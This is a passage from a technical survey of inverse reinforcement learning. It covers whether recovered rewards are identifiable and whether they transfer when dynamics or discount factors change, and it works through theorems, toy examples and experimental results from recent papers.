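These two rewards differ by S'-redistribution, which doesn't change behaviour under the original dynamics. Skalse and Abate prove that if the new dynamics differ from the old in even one state, there are two rewards that produce the same behaviour under the old dynamics but have different optimal policies under the new. Their theorem covers every behavioural model that S'-redistribution doesn't affect, including all three standard ones.

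A second theorem quantifies the disagreement with a STARC distance that ranges from 0 to 1. For any expert policy, some pairs of rewards that fit it are as far apart under the new dynamics as any two rewards can be.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to go right lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each a third of the time, and the other three directions work the same way. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of the three rightward landings, while a second gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each of the two diagonals. Trying to go right then earns an average of 1 under both. If leftward landings have the same values with the signs reversed, and landing directly above or below gives 0, the two reward functions produce identical behaviour on the slippery grid. Once the floor is dry and every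 move succeeds, the agent goes right under the first and left under the second.

Even a small change in the dynamics can make an agent with a recovered reward act differently from the expert. Suppose a third reward for the gamble pays 11 at u and −10 at v, which also averages 0.5. If the chance of reaching v rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the average drops to 0.49 × 11 − 0.51 × 10 = 0.29, and an agent with this reward switches to the safe action. The expert, whose average has only fallen to 0.49, keeps gambling. The smaller the change in the dynamics, the more extreme a reward has to be to produce such a difference, but the theorems put no limit on the size of rewards.

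The theorems are about the worst reward that fits the data. An algorithm with a sensible rule for choosing among the rewards that fit might never return a reward of 11 and −10. But the theorems do rule out a guarantee that depends only on how well the recovered reward fits the expert's behaviour in one environment.

### A changed discount factor

Skalse and Abate prove corresponding theorems for a reward learned with one discount factor and used with another, where the cause is potential shaping. These theorems require only that in at least one state the agent's choice affects where it goes next.

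The first shaped reward for the three-state world, for example, has a potential of 5 in B. It adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the true reward for entering B and subtracts 5 for leaving. With γ = 0.9, a loss of 5 one step later is discounted to 4.5, so the two cancel. With γ = 0.5, the same loss is discounted to 2.5, so entering B and leaving one step later gives a net gain of 2. The best plan under the shaped reward is then to go to B and stay there, which earns half the true reward available in A.

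### What a restricted reward can and can't do

Several well-known results show that a recovered reward does transfer despite these theorems, but they all restrict what the reward can depend on.

If the reward must have the form R(s,a), S'-redistribution cannot change it, because each state-action pair has only one value. Skalse and Abate point out that shaping is still possible in an averaged form. For any potential Φ, adding γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) to the reward leaves behaviour unchanged, and the average depends on the old dynamics. The gamble also remains ambiguous under this restriction. If the agent collects its 1 in u or v and the episode then ends, both reward functions have the permitted form and fit the expert.

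The restriction makes a second environment much more informative. If we also watch the expert after the gamble has changed, its decision to play safe rules out the reward for v. In general, a reward R(s,a) has one unknown per state and action, and these unknowns stay the same when the dynamics change.

A reward that also depends on the next state is much harder to determine, because from each environment we learn only its average over next states. In the three-state world, such a reward has 27 numbers. Three of these represent shaping, which is harmless while γ stays the same. A noisy expert's policy gives us six facts per environment, so determining the other 24 numbers would take at least four environments.

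If the reward depends only on the state, as in AIRL's transferable version, one environment can be enough. Cao and colleagues show that the expert's own policy can refute this assumption. A state-only reward fits an entropy-regularised expert only if some function v satisfies

α[log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)] = γ(E[v(s') | s,a] − E[v(s') | s,b])

for every state s and every pair of actions a and b. There are usually far more equations than unknowns. In the three-state world they require the expert to prefer A to B by the same ratio wherever it starts. If the expert goes to A less readily from C, perhaps because that trip takes more effort, no state-only reward can explain its behaviour. If the equations have a solution, it may still not be unique. Cao and colleagues give a simple test for environments in which every move succeeds, or in which each state has at least as many independent actions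 as possible next states. There the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when all states are linked in the sense that Fu and colleagues used for AIRL.

### The same reward in two environments

For rewards of the form R(s,a), the main positive result is also due to Cao and colleagues. They consider two entropy-regularised experts with the same reward but different dynamics or different discount factors. As the second section explained, a single expert's policy determines the reward once we know the expert's value function v. The two experts must give the same answer, so

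α log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')] = α log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')]

for every state and action, where the subscripts refer to the two experts. With n states and k actions, this gives nk equations for 2n unknowns. If the environments are different enough, the equations determine both value functions up to a constant, and with them the reward. It is also possible that the equations have no solution, which shows that the two experts don't share a reward R(s,a) or don't behave as the model assumes.

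In the three-state world, observing the expert under two discount factors is enough to detect shaping. Because every state offers the same moves, a noisy expert with the true reward goes to A, B and C 50.6, 30.7 and 18.6 per cent of the time whether γ is 0.9 or 0.5. The shaped reward with a potential of 1 in B, from the fourth section, predicts the same percentages for γ = 0.9, but 44.0, 39.8 and 16.2 per cent for γ = 0.5.

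This works only if the observer knows both discount factors. An experimenter can change a maze but can't set a person's discount factor, and guessing it wrong causes the same problem as a changed discount factor.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two environments are different enough. For each action a, the test places I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a) side by side, where T₁(a) and T₂(a) are the matrices of transition probabilities for that action in the two environments. It then stacks the results for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1.

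Each set of n columns describes the potentials for one environment. If a combination of columns from the first set equals a combination from the second, the corresponding change to the reward leaves the expert's behaviour the same in both environments. Adding a constant to every reward is always such a change, so the rank can't reach 2n. If the rank is 2n − 1, adding a constant is the only such change.

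Rolland and colleagues checked 100 pairs of random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. Two versions of a 100-square grid with different amounts of random slipping also met the condition. When only the discount factor differs, the condition becomes the one for recovering a state-only reward from a single expert. The random world from the second section fails this condition whatever the discount factors, because all its actions have the same effect.

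### Transfer without identification

Some parts of a reward can't be recovered, however many environments we use. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any environment with an exogenous variable, meaning one that changes independently of the agent's actions and the other variables. For example, an expert may enjoy sunshine, but a reward for sunny days doesn't affect its choices in any environment where it can't control the weather.

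For the same reason, getting this part of the reward wrong does no harm in those environments. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits the observed experts leads to an optimal policy in a given new environment if and only if watching an expert there would tell us nothing more about the reward. They express this as another condition on ranks.

One test used a grid where the state includes the direction of the wind. The behaviour of experts under four different wind distributions didn't determine the reward. Further experts added no information about it, and the recovered reward produced the optimal policy under a new distribution. Another test used an economic model of a firm that chooses how much to invest and faces exogenous productivity shocks. The rank was 552, below the 799 needed for identification. A reward learned from two firms whose shocks had standard deviations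 of 0.02 and 0.04 nevertheless transferred to a firm whose shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6. If the observer also knows that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, the behaviour of the first two firms determines it exactly.

### When two environments are almost the same

A rank condition either holds or fails, and it assumes that we know the experts' policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that such a condition can be misleading when we estimate the policies from demonstrations.

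Their example has two states and two actions, and the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, both actions have the same effect. In the second, the actions differ only in state 0, where one makes staying there more likely by an amount δ. The rank condition holds for any positive δ. But when δ is small, the expert has almost no influence over where it goes, so it chooses almost at random, as it would with the opposite reward.

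Suppose γ = 0.9, α = 1 and δ = 0.01. The expert chooses the slightly worse action about 49.8 per cent of the time, and an expert with the opposite reward would choose it about 50.2 per cent of the time. Distinguishing the two experts reliably would take about 200,000 observed choices in that state. With fewer, an IRL algorithm could easily return the opposite reward. In a new environment where the agent can choose whether to leave state 1, an agent with that reward will usually leave.

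Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore use principal angles to measure how different the two environments are. In each environment, the changes to R(s,a) that don't affect behaviour form a subspace with one dimension per state. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a vector in one subspace and a vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle when each vector must also be perpendicular to the one already chosen from its subspace, and so on. The first angle is always 0, because both subspaces contain the constant rewards. The rank condition holds exactly when the second angle, θ₂, is positive. In the two-state example, θ₂ is positive but roughly proportional to δ.

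Suppose that an algorithm finds a reward under which both experts fall short of optimal by at most ε̂. The loss from using that reward under any dynamics is then at most

ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)],

where η and σ are constants that depend on the form of regularisation and the problem.

The rewards that fit each expert are like a strip whose width reflects the uncertainty in the data. The true reward lies where the two strips cross. Their overlap is small if they cross at a right angle, but long if they are nearly parallel, and rewards at opposite ends of a long overlap can be very different. Reducing θ₂ from 90 degrees to 1 degree makes the bound about 6,600 times larger.

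The bound is far too loose for estimating how many demonstrations someone needs. For entropy-regularised experts, the factor that multiplies ε̂ grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). With three states, three actions, γ = 0.9, α = 1 and rewards between −1 and 1, it is more than 10¹⁷. The factor also grows as the expert becomes less random, because an expert that makes fewer mistakes reveals less about its reward.

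The effect of the angle also appears in experiments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recovered a reward from two experts on a windy grid, one with a northerly wind setting and the other with an easterly setting, and varied the wind's strength. Stronger wind made the two environments more different and increased θ₂. The recovered reward was then closer to the true one and transferred better to a grid with a southerly wind setting and to a windless grid with rearranged controls.

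They also show that, with a single expert, the loss in a new environment is bounded by the larger of two terms. One depends on how well the reward fits the expert. The other is proportional to D² sin²(θ_max), where θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old and new environments and D is the greatest distance between two permitted rewards. If the dynamics change only slightly, θ_max is small and so is the second term. The bound is compatible with the impossibility theorems because D is finite and the reward has the form R(s,a), which together exclude rewards like the one that assigns 11 at u and −10 at v.

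Hao and colleagues' *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also covers transfer from one source environment, but to a target known in advance. According to Villin and colleagues, it gives guarantees for a finite number of demonstrations, provided that the source data cover the states and actions that matter in the target. Good coverage doesn't remove the ambiguity from shaping, so an anchor action or something similar is still needed to fix the potential.

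### Designing environments to answer a question

If some pairs of environments reveal much more than others, it makes sense to choose them deliberately. Amin and Singh assume that the reward depends only on the state, and consider an experimenter who can impose any dynamics on a fixed set of states and then watch an optimal expert.

Their method starts with a knockout tournament. It arranges the states in pairs, and from each state the expert can either stay or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two it prefers. A single environment can contain all the pairs, so each round needs only one environment and halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar tournament finds the worst state.

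In every other state, the experimenter then lets the expert choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability p and to the best state otherwise. The expert remains wherever the gamble takes it. The experimenter raises p if the expert gambles and lowers it if the expert stays. This binary search runs for all states at once and finds the value of p at which the expert is indifferent in each.

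In the three-state world, the tournaments identify A as best and C as worst. The expert in B is indifferent when the gamble gives equal chances of A and C, so B's reward is exactly halfway between theirs. With 1,000 states, about 27 environments are enough to find every reward to within 0.01 on a scale from the worst state to the best. The number of environments grows in proportion to log(n/ε) for n states and accuracy ε.

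Few experimenters have this much control, so Amin and Singh also consider a fixed list of possible environments. At each step they choose the one guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of rewards still consistent with the data. This greedy rule eliminates almost as much as the best possible strategy while using only a logarithmic factor more environments. They tested it on ten-by-ten mazes in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. For comparison, they ran the maximum margin method on one maze at a time, trying many combinations of maze and setting. Even the best combination gave an error of more than 5 in some square's reward.

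Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, vary the reward between tasks and keep the environment fixed. A person's reward in each task is the sum of a private part, which is the same in every task, and a known part specific to that task. In driving, for example, the private part might reward courtesy towards others, while the task part rewards parking the car.

Suppose the person can either stay in their current state or go to a reference state whose total reward is 0. If the person stays in a state when its task reward is −0.3 but leaves when it is −0.4, the private reward there is between 0.3 and 0.4. The learner can adjust the task rewards of all states at once, so the number of demonstrations grows only with log(1/ε) and doesn't depend on the number of states. Because the task reward is in known units, this method also determines the scale of the private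 reward.

In the second half of the paper, an adversary may choose the tasks instead of the learner, and the learner proposes a policy for each. The person demonstrates the right behaviour only if the proposal loses more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains every private reward still possible and plans with the one at its centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner encloses the remaining half in a smaller one. Amin and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes is at most proportional to d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown reward values.

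This guarantee doesn't require the learner to identify the reward. If the adversary repeats one task forever, most of the reward stays unknown, but the learner can copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes. The learner may fail on an unfamiliar task, but it then learns something new about the reward from the correction.

### Choosing from the environments available

Both of these approaches rely on the expert's exact choices or on very flexible environments. In 2024, Thomas Kleine Buening, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis proposed a more practical method in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It selects the dynamics under which the current reward estimate is expected to perform worst. They report that it recovered more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than random selection did. However, the method has no guarantee, and choosing each environment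 requires solving many reinforcement learning problems.

Villin and colleagues later gave a method with a guarantee. They assume that the environment is easy to reconfigure, as when a robotics laboratory changes the weight or friction of an object, but that each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. In each round, the learner picks an environment from a finite list and observes m trajectories from an entropy-regularised expert. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, θ·φ(s,a).

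The method is based on a matrix that describes how strongly the expert's behaviour in an environment P would respond to a small change in the weights θ. We can learn more from demonstrations in P about the reward in directions where behaviour responds more strongly. If behaviour doesn't respond at all to a change in some direction, such as shaping or changing the rewards of unreachable states, we can't learn about the reward in that direction from any number of demonstrations in P.

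The algorithm has two phases. At first it knows too little about the reward to tell which environments are informative, so it goes through the list in turn. After this warm-up it repeats three steps:

1. Estimate θ from all the demonstrations so far.
2. For each environment, compare the information it would add in every direction with the information already collected there, and find the largest ratio.
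3. Ask for demonstrations in the environment where this ratio is highest.

For example, an environment might add 1 unit of information in a direction where the learner already has 100, and 1 unit in a direction where it has only 2. Its score is then 1/2. (The experiments used a related score that combines all directions.)

The same ratio also limits how badly the current reward can perform in an environment. When the ratio is high, behaviour there depends on parts of the reward that the data haven't yet determined. The guarantee is therefore weakest in the environment where the learner could learn most, and a demonstration there would both reduce the ambiguity and strengthen the guarantee.

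### How far the guarantee reaches

After n rounds, the loss in any environment P, on the list or not, is at most of the order of

d⋆d_U / (nm) + g⊥(P)B²,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here d_U is the number of independent directions of the reward that the listed environments can reveal between them, d⋆ is a similar number that also allows for noise in the demonstrations, and B is a limit on the length of θ. The bound requires the warm-up to take up no more than half the rounds, and m must not be too large.

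More demonstrations shrink the first term but not the second, because g⊥(P) measures how much behaviour in P depends on directions that no listed environment reveals. If every listed environment sends the gamble to u and v equally often, the preference between u and v falls into the second term, which only a different list can reduce. The second term is zero for environments on the list.

The length of the list affects the warm-up but not the first term. If the learner instead cycles through the list throughout, the corresponding bound has the number of environments in place of d_U. Active choice therefore has the better guarantee only when there are more environments than directions to learn.

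Villin and colleagues tested the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each learner had a list of ten environments and saw 100 trajectories in all. The researchers then tried its reward or policy in 1,000 new environments and recorded the worst loss. In a uniformly diverse list, a reward learned in one environment transfers about equally badly to each of the others. In an arbitrarily diverse list, some environments are much more alike than others. These are the worst losses, multiplied by 100:

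| Method | Uniformly diverse | Arbitrarily diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| RIME (one policy that imitates experts from several environments) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
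| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

With the uniformly diverse list, most of the improvement came from variety alone. Going through the environments in turn cut the loss from 18.18 to 3.15, and active choice hardly improved on that. Active choice mattered much more when the environments were unequal. In that case, the algorithm concentrated on the environments that resembled many others and on the one that resembled the others least.

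IRL in one environment transferred worse than behaviour cloning in both columns. This goes against the old claim that a recovered reward generalises better than a copied policy, but it is what one would expect from the example in the first section.

In a second test, an agent had to reach one of three goals in a maze with 49 squares, and the list contained 100 randomly built mazes. Without the warm-up, active choice needed 20 trajectories to reach the loss that going through the mazes in turn reached with 100. With the warm-up, it caught up after about 60. The guarantee applies only to the version with the warm-up, which also did slightly worse in the table. The right length for the warm-up can't be calculated because it depends on the unknown reward, so Villin and colleagues used a third of the trajectories.

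The guarantee probably doesn't explain these experimental gains from active choice either. The maze reward has 245 weights, one for each square and action, and together the mazes can reveal most of them. So d_U is probably well above the number of mazes, 100, in which case the bound for taking the mazes in turn is better than the bound for active choice.

The algorithm often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. These demonstrations can still be useful. If such a maze is open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that none of the squares it can reach is better than another.

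All these environments were small enough to list every state and calculate optimal policies exactly. Larger problems would take a lot of computation, because every time the learner updates the reward, it has to find a new optimal policy for each environment it has used. The reward must also be linear in features chosen in advance. Villin and colleagues suggest learning the features with a neural network and applying the method to its last layer, but they haven't tested this.

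The method also requires the correct value of α, the weight in the entropy-regularised model that describes how random the expert is. A wrong value adds an error that more demonstrations don't remove. The expert must also respond to each new environment as well as it did to the old one. A driver who has just moved to an icy region may brake too late for a few weeks out of habit, and if the algorithm treats the driver as already adapted, the inferred reward will wrongly favour skidding.

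## Estimating the whole set of fitting rewards and choosing from it

Often no second environment is available, and many rewards fit the data equally well. The standard methods return only one of them. Since 2021, researchers have developed methods that estimate all the rewards that fit, called the feasible reward set, and leave the choice until later. For an optimal expert, this set contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal, which is the set that Ng and Russell's inequalities describe.

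Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much data is needed to estimate the set of fitting rewards. In their setting, rewards lie between −1 and 1, tasks end after a fixed number of steps, and the learner can query any action in any state. Each query returns a next state and the expert's choice in the queried state. The learner estimates the transition probabilities from these samples, then finds the rewards that would make the expert optimal if the estimates were exact.

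### The distance between two sets

Suppose an expert takes a safe action with a reward of 0.4 and refuses a gamble that gives a reward of x half the time and nothing otherwise, where x is between 0 and 1. Refusing is optimal if 0.5x ≤ 0.4, so the feasible values of x run from 0 to 0.8. A learner who thinks the gamble succeeds 80% of the time will conclude that the feasible values run only from 0 to 0.5.

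Metelli and colleagues measure this kind of error with the Hausdorff distance. If 𝓡 is the true set, 𝓡̂ the estimated one and d a distance between single rewards, it is

max { sup_{r∈𝓡} inf_{r̂∈𝓡̂} d(r,r̂), sup_{r̂∈𝓡̂} inf_{r∈𝓡} d(r,r̂) }.

The first term is the largest distance from any true reward to the nearest estimated one, and the second is the same with the sets exchanged. In the example, the first term is 0.3, because 0.8 is 0.3 away from the nearest estimated value. The second is 0, because every estimated value is feasible. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two, 0.3. Both terms are necessary. For example, if a learner returned only x = 0.2, the second term would be 0 but the first would be 0.6.

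The result depends on d. Metelli and colleagues mostly use the largest difference between any two corresponding entries of the rewards, which is 0.3 here. They also consider the largest difference in Q*, which is 0.15 because the gamble's Q* is 0.5x. A third version measures the value lost by following the best policy for r̂ when r is the true reward, which is 0 because the safe action is best for every x in either interval. They prove that an algorithm accurate to within ε by the first distance is accurate to within a constant times Tε by the other two, where T is the number of steps in the task.

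Even a perfect estimate of the set does not resolve the original ambiguity. The true set contains both x = 0.1 and x = 0.5, but if the gamble starts to succeed every time, an agent with x = 0.1 still refuses it and an agent with x = 0.5 accepts it.

### How much data the set requires

For n states and k actions, Metelli and colleagues prove that any algorithm that gets within ε of the true set with probability 1 − δ needs, in the worst case, a number of queries at least proportional to

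T³nk(log(1/δ) + n)/ε².

Querying every action in every state equally often at every time step matches this lower bound up to constant and logarithmic factors, but those factors are enormous. With 10 states, 2 actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the lower bound is about 12,600 queries, while the guarantee for uniform querying requires about 3.6 billion. Both figures assume that the learner already knows the expert's policy. The formula is more useful for showing how the number of queries grows. For instance, halving ε quadruples it.

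The estimate works because a small error in the dynamics causes only a small error in the set, but this is no longer true under some popular restrictions on the reward. In one of the paper's examples, the expert chooses an action that leads to state s₊ slightly more than half the time and otherwise to s₋, over an action that leads to each with equal probability. If the reward depends only on the state, the expert must value s₊ at least as highly as s₋. A learner that estimates the probability of reaching s₊ as slightly below one half concludes the opposite, and the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets is at least 1, however small the error. Without the restriction, a small change in the reward for the action itself would compensate for the error. This same restriction is what lets AIRL's rewards transfer. Requiring the expert's action to be better than the alternatives by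 a minimum margin can also cause problems, because it can leave the estimated set empty.

### Recordings instead of queries

Most users of IRL have a fixed set of recordings and can't query anything. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, consider a learner with recordings of the expert and of a second policy that may explore more widely. If neither policy ever tries some action, nobody knows where it leads, so the learner can't determine the feasible set exactly even with unlimited data. They bracket it between two other sets:

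- The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under every dynamics consistent with the recordings.
- The super-feasible set contains the rewards that do so under at least one such dynamics.

The PIRLO algorithm also allows for sampling error in the transitions that do appear in the recordings. With high probability, its inner set contains only feasible rewards and its outer set contains all of them. Someone with a reward from another IRL method can use PIRLO to check whether it fits, doesn't fit, or can't be classified from the available data.

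If the expert's own recordings are the only data, the sub-feasible set contains very few interesting rewards. Lazzati and colleagues prove that every reward in it then gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state. Suppose that, in the three-state world, staying in C earns 0.5, going from C to A earns −1, and staying in A earns 1. The expert goes from C to A for a return of −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, which beats the 5 it would get by staying in C. But its recordings never show where choosing to stay in C leads. If that action also led to A, it would be worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, and the expert would be making a mistake. The sub-feasible set therefore excludes this reward, although it is the true one. It also excludes every other reward that explains an immediate sacrifice by a later gain, and Lazzati and colleagues note that this brings IRL close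 to behaviour cloning.

### A score for one reward at a time

Estimating the set becomes impractical when there are many states. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies problems in which the rewards and the dynamics are both linear in a small number of known features. This structure usually lets an algorithm generalise from a few states to the rest, but the paper proves that the number of samples of the expert's behaviour must still grow in proportion to the number of states, unless the learner knows the expert's policy in advance. The set also contains infinitely many rewards, so no program can list them all.

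They replaced it with a score that measures how badly the expert does under a proposed reward r:

C(r) = J*(r) − J^{π_E}(r),

where J* is the best possible expected return under r and J^{π_E} is the expert's. The score is 0 exactly when r is feasible. Their example is a person who chooses once between a muffin, a cake and a bad vegetable soup, and takes the muffin:

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Score |
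|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0.99 | −1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers cake | 0.99 | 1 | −1 | 0.01 |
| Loves only soup | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Likes muffins and soup, hates cake | 0.99 | −1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The feasible set excludes the last three rewards alike, though the second is nearly right. The score separates the second from the third but not from the fourth, because the person's choice of a muffin gives no information about how cake compares with soup. Lazzati and colleagues acknowledge that the score shares this limit with the feasible set. The score also depends on scale, so dividing the soup-lover's reward by 200 reduces its score from 2 to 0.01 without making it any more accurate.

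The CATY-IRL algorithm explores the environment to estimate J*(r), uses the demonstrations to estimate J^{π_E}(r), and accepts the reward if the difference, which is the reward's score, is below a threshold. Estimating every score to within ε requires a number of demonstrations that grows with T³d/ε² and a number of exploratory episodes that grows with T⁵d²/ε². Neither grows with the number of states. With the threshold set at ε, the algorithm accepts every feasible reward with high probability, and any other reward it accepts has a true score of at most 2ε. The user has to supply the rewards to test. The paper includes no experiments.

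### Choosing for the worst case

Metelli and colleagues left open how a guarantee about the whole set relates to a single reward chosen from it. A small Hausdorff distance ensures only that the chosen reward is close to some feasible reward, so it may still be far from the true one.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, begin with what the user wants to do. Let x be the thing to deploy, such as a policy or a prediction, and let L(r,x) be the loss it would cause if r were the true reward. They choose the x that minimises

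max_{r∈𝓡} L(r,x).

Since the true reward is in 𝓡, the actual loss can't exceed this minimum, which they call the uninformativeness of the data for that purpose.

Suppose A disappears from the three-state world, and we know only that the reward lies between 0 and 1 and fits the perfect expert. B might be worth 1 and C 0, or the reverse. A policy that always goes to the same state could lose 10, while one that splits its visits evenly can lose at most 5, so the even split is the robust choice. Under the true reward it loses 2.5, compared with 5 for an agent that optimises the swapped reward.

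Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, applies the rule to estimating how much better one policy is than another under the unknown reward. It finds the smallest difference in return, m, and the largest, M, that any feasible reward allows. The best estimate is the midpoint (M + m)/2, and its error is at most (M − m)/2. In a small simulation, a person called Alice had preferences about three kinds of object on a road. After six pieces of feedback, the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returned 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82. The true difference was 0.39. Using an arbitrary reward from the set could have led to an error of 1.64. Because the range includes 0, the feedback didn't determine which policy Alice preferred, and a method that returned a single reward would not have shown this.

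The guarantee for finite data requires that some reward satisfy every constraint by some margin. No reward can make an expert better than optimal, so the user has to specify that the expert may be slightly suboptimal, even when the expert is perfect.

The rule needs no prior, but it needs limits on the reward and a loss that reflects the intended use. If the reward itself will be deployed and the loss is its Euclidean distance from the true reward, the rule picks the Chebyshev centre of the feasible set, which is the centre of the smallest ball that contains the set. If the expert is optimal and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the feasible set always contains the all-zero and all-one rewards, which are at opposite corners of the space of possible rewards. The centre is then a reward of 0.5 everywhere, whatever the expert did, and an agent with that reward has no reason to prefer any action.

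### The average reward and the smallest

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, also by Lazzati and Metelli, instead uses the centroid, the average of the rewards in a bounded part of the set, and gives a closed formula for it. In the three-state world with rewards between 0 and 1, the centroid is 0.75 for A and 0.375 for each of B and C. As with the mean reward in Bayesian IRL, the best policy for the centroid has the highest average return over the rewards being averaged.

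The centroid does not protect against the worst case. Once A is gone, it makes B and C equally good, so an agent may go to C forever. It also treats all the included rewards as equally likely, so the limits act as a prior. If the limits let the reward for B fall to −1 but the reward for C only to 0, the centroid would rank C above B without any evidence from the expert.

For an entropy-regularised expert, the feasible rewards of the form R(s,a) are the logarithm of the policy plus potential shaping, as the second section explained. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, choose the potential that makes the average squared reward as small as possible, with each state and action weighted by how often the expert visits it in the long run. Exactly one reward achieves this. For the noisy expert in the three-state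 world, with α = 1, it is:

| | to A | to B | to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| from A | 0.36 | 0.08 | −0.20 |
| from B | 0.11 | −0.17 | −0.44 |
| from C | −0.14 | −0.42 | −0.69 |

The true reward for going to A is 1 from everywhere, but here the same move earns 0.36 from A and −0.14 from C. The average squared reward is 0.08, compared with 0.58 for the true reward. Where evidence is missing, the result relies on an assumption that the expert's usual steps have rewards close to zero, much like the Gaussian prior in the third section.

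Belomestny and colleagues call this reward a canonical representative and say that it doesn't remove the ambiguity. They guarantee how quickly an estimate approaches it. If the states fill a d-dimensional cube and Q* has smoothness b (roughly, b derivatives), the squared error after N recorded steps falls in proportion to N^{−2b/(2b+d)}, apart from logarithmic factors. With d = 4 and b = 2 this is 1/√N, so halving the squared error takes four times as much data. They prove that no method can improve on this rate for rewards whose potential is already fixed. The error is averaged over the expert's visits, so it may be large where the expert seldom goes.

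### Demonstrators who fall short

In practice, demonstrations often come from several people, none of whom is optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask the user to declare a limit ε_k on how far each demonstrator k falls short of the best possible return. A reward is feasible if

J*(r) − J^{π_k}(r) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k.

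The left side is the compatibility score from above. Each demonstrator adds a constraint, so new data can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

Even a poor demonstrator can be informative. Fix the reward for A at 1 in the three-state world, so that the best return is 10, and suppose a second person always goes to B. If we know that this person's return is at most 5 below the best, the reward for B must be at least 0.5, which rules out the swapped reward. We couldn't have inferred this from the person's trajectories without the declared limit. But a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, as declaring 4 instead of 5 would do here by requiring a reward of at least 0.6 for B. When the limits are unknown, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them while checking how well the reward performs on held-out data.

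Their main theorem gives conditions under which imperfect demonstrators rule out every reward that makes the truly optimal policy more than slightly suboptimal. No demonstrator has to be nearly optimal, but together they must provide evidence against each of the bad rewards. Many rewards may remain, including constant ones. The method then picks the reward under which the average demonstrator most outperforms a baseline policy, such as one that acts at random. This assumes the user is right that the baseline is worse.

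In a test of the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the recovered reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum entropy method, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fits the demonstrators' habits, which reflect their ignorance of the other shortcuts.

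In a second test, they fine-tuned a small language model on arithmetic problems that required five software tools, using demonstrators who could each use one tool correctly. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five. The maximum entropy baseline averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing. Neither test changed the dynamics, so the results don't show whether the recovered rewards transfer to new dynamics.

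### What more trajectories can settle

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's fast rates concern the part of the reward that behaviour reveals. Earlier guarantees for this kind of IRL showed the excess loss falling in proportion to 1/√N for N trajectories, so a tenfold improvement required a hundred times as much data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a rate of 1/N, so the same improvement requires only ten times as much. The squared error in the reward weights falls at the same rate, as described in the second section. They also show that no method can substantially improve on the 1/N rate when the dynamics are deterministic and the behavioural model is correct.

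That error weights each mistake in the reward by how much it affects behaviour. Suppose an estimate for the three-state world is wrong only about C, by 0.5. This adds about 0.04 per move to the weighted squared error for the noisy expert with α = 1, but only about 0.00000001 for a nearly perfect expert with α = 1/20. The 1/N rate applies to both experts, but for the second one the estimate can still be seriously wrong about C when the weighted error is tiny.

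Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show that, with unlimited data, the objective behind maximum causal entropy IRL and GAIL is equivalent to maximum likelihood. Two rewards that lead to the same policy give each trajectory the same probability, so, as in Bayesian IRL, no amount of data can distinguish them. In the discounted three-state world, the three numbers that the noisy expert leaves free would still be free after a million trajectories.

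## Recovering rewards from people and from language models

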